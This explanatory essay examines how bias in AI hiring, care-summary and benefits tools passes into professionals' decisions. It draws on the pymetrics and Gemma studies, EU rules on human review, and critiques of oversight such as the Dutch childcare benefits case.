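# How AI bias passes to the professionals who use it, and what human review and audits can do about it

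## What it means for AI bias to pass into a professional's decision

In AI-assisted decision-making, a software system produces a score, a ranking or text about a person, and a professional then decides that person's case. Recruiters, lenders, judges, doctors and social workers increasingly work this way. The appeal is that software can handle the volume of cases while a person still makes the final decisions, but the arrangement can also lead to discrimination. *AI bias* is a systematic difference in an AI system's outputs that disadvantages a group of people without a relevant reason. *Bias propagation* occurs when that bias passes into the decisions of the people who use the outputs.

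An *operator* is a professional who makes or confirms a decision with an AI output in view. A *reviewer* is an operator whose specific task is to check an AI output, or a decision that rests on one, and who has the power to change the result. *Human review* is the requirement or practice of having a person examine an AI output before it takes effect or reconsider the decision afterwards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes human oversight as the safeguard on which every regulatory regime relies, but the phrase covers different jobs. A person "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in for exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and looks at overall performance.

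Policy on AI bias in professional decisions has taken three approaches. The first would require human review wherever an AI system affects people's prospects. The second rests on the view that review catches too little bias to be relied on in this way. The third relies mainly on the *bias audit*, a test of whether an AI system's outputs, or the decisions people make with it, differ between groups. The choice among them depends on facts that are still in dispute: whether operators adopt AI bias, whether professionals correct it at work, and whether review can be made to catch more of it. It also depends on whether legal rules can distinguish real review from a formality.

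### From training data to decision and back

Suppose a woman applies for an analyst's job at a bank that screens applicants with software from pymetrics, a hiring-technology company. Pymetrics is the *developer*, the organisation that makes the AI system. The bank is the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it to decide about people. The example follows pymetrics' process between 2018 and 2022, as described in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026).

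Before she applies, the bank picks at least 50 people who already do the job, and their results on a set of online games become the examples of what to look for. The developer then trains a model to distinguish those results from random profiles in the pymetrics database. Bias can enter here even if nobody intends harm and the data don't mention race or sex. If the bank has mostly hired from one group, a style of play common in that group may help the model distinguish employees from the random profiles, and the model will then favour that style in every applicant. *Secondary Bounded Rationality* (2025) argues that hiring models of this type, which learn from successful employees, also learn the norms earlier managers used to decide who was successful. The US Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), issued with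 other federal agencies, listed other sources of bias: unrepresentative data, models too opaque for anyone to check, and developers who misjudge the setting in which people will use their product.

The applicant now plays 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, processing speed and trust. The model turns her results into a number between 0 and 1. The system labels her "recommend" if the number is above 0.5 and "do not recommend" if it is below, and the bank receives the label. On average, 41.8% of applications were labeled "do not recommend".

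What happens next to an applicant depends heavily on whether the system recommends her. A position in the data drew 2,404 applications on average, far more than a recruiter can read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as equivalent to rejection. If she is not recommended, the bias may pass into the outcome without any human judgement. If she is recommended, a recruiter reads her application already knowing the label. Two tendencies can then affect the recruiter's decisions. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what the machine missed. A recruiter who reads only the recommended applications shows the second kind. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow AI advice more readily when it fits what one already believes about a group. A recruiter with doubts about older applicants might accept a low score for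 a man of 58 but query the same score for a man of 28. A decision that departs from the recommendation is called an *override*.

It is hard to tell from a decision alone whether the AI's bias passed into it, because the recruiter might have rejected the woman anyway. It is easier to tell by comparing decisions about the same person made with different AI outputs in view. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, builds its framework on this comparison and examines whether expert reviewers buffer variation in a score or transmit it to their decisions. This question can be answered without first settling whether the human or the algorithm was right.

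The decision then becomes part of the bank's data. If the bank hires someone else, that person joins the workforce from which it will pick its next set of model employees. The rejected woman leaves no record of how well she would have done, so the bank's files can't show that the model was wrong about her. Engineers call this a feedback loop. According to *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), such loops can preserve or enlarge a bias even where the developer has corrected for it, because the usual corrections assume that the system doesn't change. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) observes that people also contribute to the loop, since today's hire sits on tomorrow's hiring committee and people tend to favour candidates who resemble them. The pymetrics records stop at the recommendation, so for that company the feedback loop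 is inferred from how it built its models and has not been measured.

### What the operator sees

Software can present the same calculation to an operator in several forms, and the form affects what the operator can disagree with. Some pymetrics clients saw two labels. Others had the software split the upper group into "recommend" and "highly recommend", sometimes shown in red, yellow and green, and others saw five tiers.

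A *score* shows how highly the system rates someone and leaves the operator to decide how low is too low. A *ranking* shows the order of applicants but not the gaps between their scores. When many applicants have nearly equal scores, a small bias can cost someone dozens of places, and the recruiter can't see how small the difference was. A *shortlist* hides everyone who isn't on it, so the recruiter has nothing to override. Human-resources software from Workday, an American company, takes more than one of these forms. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) lists a feature that compares a résumé with a job posting, another that measures how well an application matches the opening, and a third, Fetch, that brings past applicants to a recruiter's attention. The recruiter never considers the people Fetch passes over, so no one decides to reject them.

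A summary or draft may contain no recommendation at all. Dozens of English local authorities are piloting "digital scribes". *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026) explains that these tools record and transcribe care assessments and summarise them into standard templates. A social worker who distrusts a score of 0.31 knows which figure to question, but a slanted summary changes the evidence itself, so even faultless reasoning from it will lead to a slanted conclusion. To catch the slant, the social worker has to go back to the full file, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

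A draft comes even closer to the decision because it supplies wording for the operator to use as her own. Whatever she leaves unedited enters the record under her name, and later colleagues will read it as her professional observation. In a discussion of transcription tools that 85 local authorities use for social care, CARE's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that mistaken warnings about suicidal thoughts have entered official records.

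### One system, many operators

Biased software can harm applicants at many organisations, while a prejudiced recruiter harms only the applicants they handle. Workday told a US court in November 2026 that more than 11,500 organisations use its products, though each customer decides which features to switch on. Adoption is also rising quickly. The Society for Human Resource Management, a professional body, put the share of organisations using AI in human resources at 26% in 2024 and 43% in 2025 (quoted in Curry, 2026, *Stanford Study*).

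Bommasani and colleagues looked for the effect of this reach in the pymetrics data. They found 42 models that more than one employer used. Someone who applied to two employers using the same model would get the same score from both, but few people applied that way. More often, different models from the same developer assessed an applicant for different jobs. Among these applicants, 10% of those who applied to four positions were recommended for none, a higher share than independent decisions would produce. The simulations suggested that an applicant would need about 25 applications to keep the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

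For comparison, the researchers used an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections at different firms overlapped no more than expected by chance. But the comparison is limited because the economists made their applicants about equally appealing. Real applicants vary in quality, and independent recruiters with good judgement would also turn down the same weak candidates. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of applicant quality, so they cannot tell whether the applicants every model rejected would have done the jobs well.

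A biased system's reach would matter less if each operator checked its output independently. A second opinion is valuable because the second person can make different mistakes from the first, but an operator who sees the AI's answer before forming a view has already lost some of that independence. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) calls it a procedural weakness that the human usually decides after the AI has given its output, and so has to sort good advice from bad. It proposes instead that the person and the system judge each case separately, with a second person to break ties. Experiments can test how far people rely on biased advice. In one, reported in *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) had volunteers screen résumés alongside a racially biased simulated AI.

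The people being judged can see neither influence. A rejected applicant does not learn her score or whether a recruiter looked at it, and she cannot compare her treatment with anyone else's. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports a plaintiff's allegation that Workday's software kept him out of more than 100 jobs before any employer had considered him. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a class action over its screening tools, Workday says it is "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" the plaintiffs challenge. More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of that case. To remain in it, they must show that they were "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened", and Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored them. Applicants are badly placed to produce such evidence, whether or not Workday is right.

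### Evidence that the outputs can be biased

This matters mainly if the outputs are unfair, which can be assessed using selection rates and impact ratios. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who receive the favourable outcome. Its *impact ratio* is that rate divided by the rate of the most selected group. For example, if a group's rate is 30% and the most selected group's rate is 50%, the first group's impact ratio is 0.60. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Such a gap is called *adverse impact* if it is also statistically significant.

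Bommasani and colleagues applied this measure to 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Pymetrics supplied the data but had no power to edit or veto the research. The researchers counted only applicants who had stated their race, and only positions with at least 30 such applicants. They calculated the ratios both for all the applications pooled and for each position separately.

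| Group | Selection rate, all positions pooled | Impact ratio, pooled | Positions with adverse impact against the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 0.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 0.8% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 5.3% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 10.6% |

Across all positions combined, every group is well above the 0.8 threshold, which agrees with the company's published results. When each position is tested separately, about one in ten fails for Black applicants (17.6% before correcting for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions at once). The failing positions were popular, receiving 25.9% of all applications from Black candidates and 14.7% of those from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended both groups at the same rate as the most favoured group in those positions, roughly 40,800 more applications would have gone forward. Pooling the results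 hides these disparities because opposite errors cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026) gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse work but rarely for finance.

These gaps arose even though applicants gave the models no name, age or race, and pymetrics tries to remove bias from each model it builds. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, guessed in *Q&A* (Smith, 2026) that behaviour in the games is a proxy for race. One game measures appetite for risk by having the player pump up balloons, and people who have experienced poverty may show caution differently. She said the study has no causal evidence for this.

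The result also does not quite prove AI bias in the strict sense. A difference in selection rates is bias only if no relevant reason explains it, and the researchers could not rule out such reasons because they had no measure of how applicants would have performed. They also do not know what hiring managers did with the recommendations. However, they expect their count of affected applications to be too low, because most applicants did not state their race and the analysis therefore left out many positions.

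*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025), a London School of Economics study, addresses the relevant-reason problem by changing only the person's gender. Rickman took real descriptions of the needs of 617 older people from a London local authority and made a second version of each with the gender switched, so that Mrs Smith with dementia became Mr Smith with dementia. He removed cases where the switch would make no sense, such as a history of mastectomy. Four language models then summarised both versions at six different lengths, producing 48 summaries per person and 29,616 in all. Because the medical facts in each pair are identical, there can be no relevant reason for a consistent difference between the male and female summaries.

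Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any of the measures, but Google's Gemma, from the same generation, showed many. Gemma's summaries used "complex" 167 times for men and 105 times for women, and "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women. Of 19 uses of "disabled", 18 described men. In one pair of summaries based on the same file, the man "has a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman is living alone and, despite her limitations, "independent and able to maintain her personal care". Rickman found that Gemma had invented almost no illnesses for the men, so the differences came mainly from details it left out of the women's summaries.

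Whether a difference in wording puts someone at a disadvantage depends on the decision it is used for. By the study's sentiment measures, Gemma wrote more negatively about men. In a job reference, that would hurt them. But councils allocate care according to need, so a more negative description is more likely to bring help.

How much of this bias reaches actual care is unknown. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) states that over half of England's local authorities use language models to support social workers, but that it is unclear which ones. Rickman tested the models on his own equipment and did not examine any council's product or any social worker's decision. The Guardian's *AI tools used by English councils downplay women's health issues, study finds* (2025) reports Google's reply that he had used the first generation of Gemma, which was by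 then in its third, and that newer versions should do better. They may well do so, but the contrast with Llama 3 is arguably the more lasting finding. A council might have thought the two models interchangeable, yet they treated women's needs differently, and only a test of this kind would have shown the difference.

### How much bias gets through

Both studies examine only the AI's output. For simple cases, we can calculate how an operator's involvement affects a biased output, and the results are less reassuring than one might expect.

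In a hypothetical example, two groups, A and B, are equally qualified, and reviewers working without AI select 40% of each. An AI system recommends 50% of A and 30% of B, an impact ratio of 30/50, or 0.60. When the reviewers see its recommendations, they follow them in 80% of cases, regardless of group, and decide the remaining 20% as they did before. The selection rate is then 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 40% = 48% for A and 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 40% = 32% for B. The impact ratio of the reviewers' decisions is 32/48, or 0.67.

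So reviewers who were even-handed on their own, and who set the AI aside in one case out of five, raised the ratio only from 0.60 to 0.67 and narrowed the gap only from 20 percentage points to 16. If *f* is the share of cases in which reviewers follow the AI, group A's rate is 40 + 10*f* per cent and group B's is 40 − 10*f* per cent. The ratio reaches 0.8 when *f* is about 0.44. Reviewers would then be disregarding the AI more often than they followed it, which might leave the deployer little reason to buy it.

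The 80% is an assumption, and real rates vary a good deal. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, cites a trial in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendation 70% of the time, and other studies in which overrides were common. The ratio in the example would be 0.70 if the rate were 70%.

The example so far assumes that the reviewers' independent decisions don't depend on group. In practice, their overrides can favor one group. Suppose the reviewers adopt the seemingly humane policy of accepting every positive recommendation and reconsidering only the negative ones. They overturn 20% of the negatives in group A and 5% in group B. Out of 1,000 people in A, the AI recommends 500 and the reviewers select 100 of the other 500, for a selection rate of 60%. Out of 1,000 in B, the AI recommends 300 and the reviewers select 35 of the other 700, for a rate of 33.5%.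 The ratio of B's rate to A's is 0.56, worse than the 0.60 the AI produced alone.

| Who decides | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers without AI | 40% | 40% | 1.00 |
| AI alone | 50% | 30% | 0.60 |
| Reviewers follow AI in 80% of cases | 48% | 32% | 0.67 |
| Reviewers follow AI in 44% of cases | 44.4% | 35.6% | 0.80 |
| Reviewers overturn 20% of negatives in A, 5% in B | 60% | 33.5% | 0.56 |
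| Reviewers overturn 20% of negatives in both | 60% | 44% | 0.73 |

Every override in the fifth row helped someone, and more people in both groups were selected than under the AI alone. A manager who inspected the overrides one at a time might find nothing wrong with any of them, because the harm is in who did not get one. In the last row, reviewers overturn the same share of negatives in both groups, and the ratio is still below 0.8. With A's rate at 60%, they would need to overturn about 26% of B's negatives to reach 0.8, which means correcting more for the group that the system had marked down.

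Professionals can also be selective in overriding favourable recommendations. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes a lender who receives a positive but uncertain prediction and refuses the loan anyway. If lenders do this more often to members of a protected group, those members would have done better with no human involved. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) recounts a similar pattern in Kentucky, where judges were more likely to override a low-risk score when the defendant was Black. Overrides can also reduce disparities. *Better Together?* (2025) found that staff at a child-protection agency who screened cases with an algorithm's help produced smaller disparities by race, ethnicity, gender and social position than the algorithm would have produced alone.

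## The case for requiring human review

Professionals' overrides can widen disparities as well as narrow them, so supporters of mandatory human review need a better argument than that people are fairer than software. The European Union requires human review in both the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the AI Act of 2024. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, human oversight aims to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights".

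Protection from discrimination is one of those rights, so three legal scholars at KU Leuven conclude in *Better Together?* that the reviewer's job includes countering bias. They concede that this may be a lot to expect, but point out that "the regulator opted to place human beings to counteract AI unfairness". They also describe human involvement as "a normative and political choice" that a society might still make even if software could do the overseeing.

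### What a person can add

A person may know things that the system doesn't. *Better Together?* gives the example of an employee who misses deadlines after a personal loss. Software that scores performance records the missed deadlines but not the loss, while a manager who knows about the loss can allow more time. The manager only has to see that the record is incomplete, not detect any bias. Because this kind of review corrects one case at a time, it is not mainly a remedy for bias. It narrows a gap between groups only if the missing facts are more common in the group that the system marks down. That might happen if the software penalised career breaks and most of the people who took them were women.

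The argument most relevant to bias is that a reviewer can notice an unfair pattern. In Europe, software searches airline passenger records for possible criminals, and police officers review its results before investigating anyone further. One official reason for this review is that officers can counterbalance the software's bias.

This argument holds only if the reviewer can detect bias, which is hard because bias against a group seldom shows in a single case. The hypothetical AI system recommends 50% of group A and 30% of group B, although the groups are equally qualified. A recruiter who handles 20 people from each group would see, on average, 10 recommendations for A and 6 for B. But a fair system that recommended 40% of both groups would produce a gap of four or more, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. With 200 people from each group, the expected gap is 40 recommendations,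 and the fair system would almost never produce one that large.

A manager who sees the totals could notice a pattern that her recruiters could not, but only if she also knew which group each applicant belonged to. Recent amendments to the AI Act make it easier to use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that the amendments create no duty to look for bias.

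Another argument for human review is that it makes someone responsible for the decision. An AI system has no legal personality, so a patient can't sue it, and the prospect of paying damages can't make it more careful. If a doctor reviews and confirms the system's diagnosis, the patient can hold the doctor to account if it proves wrong, even if doctors rarely catch the software's mistakes. But this gives only limited support for requiring review, since the law could hold the hospital liable without any reviewer. Making reviewers responsible can also be unfair to them. *Better Together?* describes the people who carry out oversight as "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain", who may bear a disproportionate burden if the law doesn't also require their organisation to oversee the system properly.

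A human reviewer can also hear objections. If an applicant points out that her credit file includes someone else's missed payments, the reviewer only has to check. Human review can therefore help even if reviewers are bad at finding errors unprompted. Objections work best for mistakes that applicants can see, and not for bias that only a comparison with other applicants would reveal.

The remaining argument for human review is that people can respond with empathy. A teacher whose student keeps failing may talk to him, learn that he looks after his siblings, and offer tutoring or a later deadline, whereas under a fixed standard he would lose marks. This benefit doesn't depend on detecting bias either. But people may empathize with some groups more than others, and helping one group more often can widen the gap between them.

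Defenders of human review could therefore have good reasons to require it even if they can't show that it reduces bias. But those reasons aren't evidence that review protects anyone from discrimination, which is one of its purposes under the AI Act.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble mentions online credit applications and recruitment as examples. An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

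An organisation that relies on contract or consent must provide safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own suitable safeguards.

Suppose the bank that screened applicants with online games were in the EU. If it rejected everyone labeled "do not recommend" without anyone looking at their applications, it would be making solely automated decisions. It would need one of the three exceptions, and if it relied on contract or consent, a rejected applicant could insist that a person consider her case. If a recruiter saw the label but properly considered her application before rejecting her, the decision would not be solely automated, and Article 22 would not give her that right.

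If a recruiter's quick glance counted as human involvement, a bank could use it to avoid giving an applicant a proper review. *Better Together?* discusses guidance on this problem from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of national regulators that preceded the European Data Protection Board. Under that guidance, the person involved must have "the authority and competence to change the decision", because otherwise the involvement is a "token gesture". The EU's Court of Justice has also ruled on how much involvement is enough. In practice, reviewers may fall short because they have too little time, poor training or no formal power to overrule the system.

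In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The new wording would have kept much the same exceptions but replaced the prohibition with a permission subject to conditions. It would also have let a company use the contract exception even where a person could make the decision instead.

The proposal met resistance. *The Digital Omnibus*, from EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, describes Article 22 as one of the GDPR's "key safeguards against harmful automated decision-making". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, asked for the change to be clearer (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus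 Proposal*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Negotiators for the member states moved back towards the original. The Council of the EU's April 2026 paper, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)*, keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but also keeps the easier contract exception. The member states agreed an overall position on the package in October.

The EU has not adopted the change, however, so Article 22 still applies in its original wording. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* explains that talks between the EU institutions have to wait until the European Parliament settles its own position. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported on 7 December 2026 that Parliament's negotiations had paused after a split in its largest political group.

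### Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act

The AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes after seeing an AI's output, which Article 22 leaves out. Its human oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, credit, education and law enforcement. These duties fall first on the developer, which the Act calls the provider.

Article 14 requires the developer to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to put in place. In hiring software, a built-in measure might be a screen that shows how close an applicant came to the cut-off, with a button to override the recommendation. Other articles require the system to keep logs and to come with instructions that help the deployer interpret its outputs.

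Together, these measures must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on what the system produces, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act stresses this for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions, the kind that recruiters and social workers mostly use.

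Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, though the deployer may organise the work as it likes. At the bank, this would mean recruiters who know what the games measure and can put forward an applicant the system has marked down, and it should also mean a manager who supports them when they do.

*Better Together?* identifies a weakness in this division of labour. The developer makes most of the choices about oversight but may know little about where the deployer will use the system. The deployer knows the setting and the people affected, but its role is mainly to carry out the developer's measures. The Act doesn't require them to work out suitable measures together before the system is first used. Developers must monitor their products once they are on the market, so they may learn later that a measure isn't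 working.

Article 14 also focuses on technical features such as interfaces and contains little on how the deployer should organise the work. Neither article limits how many cases a reviewer may have to handle in a day. A recruiter who has the authority to override the system but only 30 seconds for each application may have little chance to do so.

### When the duties begin

Articles 14 and 26 don't yet bind the bank. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit software, from 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved that date to 2 December 2027. For AI used as a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies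 would use to show compliance weren't ready.

Some systems may remain exempt for longer. Orrick explains that a stand-alone system already on the market before 2 December 2027 will face the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Cooley adds that the developer can keep selling the same model after the deadline if its design stays materially unchanged. A bank could therefore install hiring software in 2027 and stay outside Articles 14 and 26 indefinitely without substantially modifying it. Systems used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are not modified.

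The amending regulation changed when the human oversight rules apply but not what they require. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online guide, lists eleven changes to the Act, and none of them rewrites Article 14 or 26. One weakens a general duty on AI literacy that has applied since February 2025. Developers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but according to the guide they now have to take measures to support that understanding. Cooley reads the new wording as a duty on the Commission and national governments to help companies, but agrees that individual organisations now have less to prove. Article 26 still requires oversight to be given to trained people, but it does not apply until December 2027, so until then only the weaker literacy duty applies.

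### Awareness of automation bias and detection of biased outputs

Article 14 requires less than its aim suggests. The developer must enable overseers to stay aware that people rely too much on machines, but neither Article 14 nor Article 26 sets a minimum share of biased outputs that overseers must catch, or requires anyone to measure how many they miss.

Even if the bank complies in full, its recruiters can still pass on the model's bias. They may take a course on automation bias, see a reminder on the screen, and be free to override any label without asking permission, but the model still favours group A. A recruiter who knows that people defer to software may look hard at an application and find no reason to disagree with the label, because the bias shows only in the totals.

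The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions for policing and border control, Article 14 forbids the deployer to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. They may still miss an error, but they have to check the match itself. Article 14 has no such rule for hiring or lending.

Some of the Act's tools may also make overseers less critical. *Better Together?* cites research in which people took an explanation as general evidence that a system was competent and didn't engage with its content. Explanations can even increase trust in a malfunctioning system. The Act relies on transparency to support oversight but doesn't account for these effects.

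Defenders reply that the reviewer was never supposed to be the only protection. Article 14 directs oversight particularly at risks that persist after the developer has met the Act's other requirements, which include rules on the quality of training data. This is a fair reading of the law, and it helps explain why the law sets no detection target. But this arrangement also leaves the reviewer with the hardest cases, because a bias that has survived the developer's own checks is probably not one that a recruiter will notice in a single application.

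A second reply is that reviewers can improve. *Better Together?* accepts that oversight is "not a panacea" and that even people with training, time and authority may be poor at detecting AI errors. But the Leuven paper also points to a framework by Langer, Baum and Schlicker for identifying what helps people detect inaccurate and unfair outputs. On this view, poor review is a reason to improve the conditions of review, whereas critics such as the policy scholar Ben Green doubt that people can review AI outputs reliably at all. The disagreement is empirical, and the European Commission has run its own experiment on it. Researchers can use the framework to decide which conditions to test, but it isn't evidence that reviewers will catch more bias once those conditions are in place.

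The same scholars also argue for a more demanding interpretation of the law. Because oversight is meant partly to prevent discrimination, they think deployers should tell overseers which groups the system affects and in what setting. They also think that because deployers are free to organise oversight, they are obliged to specify the overseers' tasks and test them before assigning them. A bank that followed this advice would have to find out whether its recruiters could recognise a biased recommendation, which is much closer to what the position requires. But the obligation to test is the scholars' interpretation, which neither article states expressly, and a regulator might settle for less.

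The last reply is that an imperfect safeguard is better than none. *Better Together?* concludes that, despite the objections, the extra protection seems preferable, at least from a regulator's point of view. This is persuasive if a weak reviewer at worst changes nothing, but less so if reviewers' selective overrides add to the system's bias. To find out which is true, a deployer would have to compare the system's recommendations with the final decisions for each group.

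## The case against relying on human review

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) argues that people can't reliably do the checking that oversight rules assign to them, and that the rules therefore make faulty systems look safe and let the people who chose those systems avoid responsibility. According to Green, even a reviewer who never changes a decision can do harm, because an agency or a court may accept software that it would have refused without her. Much of his criticism also applies to private organisations, because many of the rules he studied cover them too.

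### What 41 policies ask of reviewers

Green collected 41 documents that prescribe human oversight or give official guidance on it. Of these, 23 are laws or bills and eight are policy guidance. The other ten are manuals, policies and court rulings on disputed American software, namely the risk scores that criminal courts use and a tool that screens reports of child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania.

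Twenty of the laws and bills restrict "solely" automated decisions, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Green objects that in courts and welfare agencies a person usually makes the final decision already, so these laws don't apply to the systems that cause the most concern. Elsewhere, an organization may be able to avoid the restriction by adding a token reviewer. Twelve of the laws let people ask for a human to reconsider the decision afterwards, but that helps only those who know about the right and are able to wait.

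Another fourteen documents stress that officials must have discretion to depart from the software's advice. Allegheny County answered worries about its tool by pointing out that supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to pursue. Green replies that people use this discretion badly. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges made the opposite mistake, often overriding recommendations to release defendants, with the same racial skew as in Kentucky.

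The remaining seven policies, among them the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, require oversight to be "meaningful". None of them defines the word precisely, but Green finds that they broadly expect a reviewer to have the authority to disagree, to understand how the system works, and to weigh all the relevant information herself. Most judges and caseworkers already have the authority. The policies rely on explanations to help them understand the system, but in experiments explanations didn't help people use predictions better. Automation bias also undermines independent judgement, and it persists even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

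The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983. An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than the staff, and then asks the same staff to notice when the machine is wrong. Green thinks judging a prediction can be harder than making one. He accepts that better training and design might help, and says that how much they can help is an open empirical question.

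### Who takes the blame

Green's second claim is clearest in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court worried that the scores might be wrong or biased, but it still let judges consult them at sentencing, provided that they used their discretion and saw a list of the concerns about the tool. It then upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. There is no reason to show a judge a score that can't change the sentence. If the score can change it, the doubts about its accuracy and fairness remain, and a judge with one defendant in front of her can't settle them.

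Human review also changes who is held responsible for mistakes. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for a system she barely controlled, and so protects the system and its owners.

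One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency pumps because they believed too much water was flowing, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator for the water level that mattered, and the managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe and kept the reactor running. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but objects that only they were blamed.

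Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition match that was plainly wrong. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. The chief said that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", though he also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. He and the vendors had chosen to use it, while the detective had only decided how to follow up one match.

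This weakens the argument that review at least makes someone responsible, because that person may be the wrong one. But the concept fits biased hiring or lending less well. People look for someone to blame after a meltdown or a wrongful arrest, but a recruiter who follows a biased label will probably never be blamed, because nobody will trace the rejection back to the label. Human involvement still helps the developer in such cases, though less visibly. Workday's defence that it made none of the challenged decisions works only because its customers' staff are supposed to have made them.

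### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount later, so a family that has received too much must repay the excess. From April 2013 to November 2019, the tax authority's benefits office used a risk classification model to choose which claims its officials should check by hand.

The office trained the model on earlier claims that officials had found correct or incorrect. The model compared each new claim with those examples on several dozen indicators, including income, the distance between home and nursery, whether the parent was single, and whether the parent was Dutch. It then gave the claim a score between 0 and 1. Not being Dutch raised the score, but not enough to make it high without other indicators. The office had included nationality partly because of a recent benefits fraud involving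 Bulgarians and partly because staff believed that foreign applicants made more mistakes.

Officials then checked the claims with the highest scores. According to a letter from the finance ministry to parliament (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021), they knew neither a claim's score nor why it had reached them. They checked whether it met the legal conditions and asked the parents for documents if something looked wrong. Payment on a new claim was delayed, sometimes for months. If the office failed to record the documents properly, it could wrongly cut the benefit.

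Officials couldn't defer to a score they hadn't seen, but hiding it did nothing about the bias in who got checked. Imagine 10,000 Dutch and 10,000 non-Dutch families, with a small mistake in one claim out of ten in each group. The model sends officials 100 Dutch claims and 300 non-Dutch ones, and within each group it is no better than chance at picking claims with mistakes. The officials apply the rules perfectly and find 10 mistakes among the Dutch families and 30 among the others. Every correction is legally sound, but non-Dutch families get three times as many despite making mistakes at the same rate. The officials can't see this, because they never receive the other 990 Dutch and 970 non-Dutch claims that contain mistakes.

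The corrections could be ruinous. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the office could reclaim everything a family had received, and stop future payments, over a missing signature. Officials could label a parent a fraudster for even a small error. If a parent labelled this way owed more than €3,000, the office also presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let her repay in instalments.

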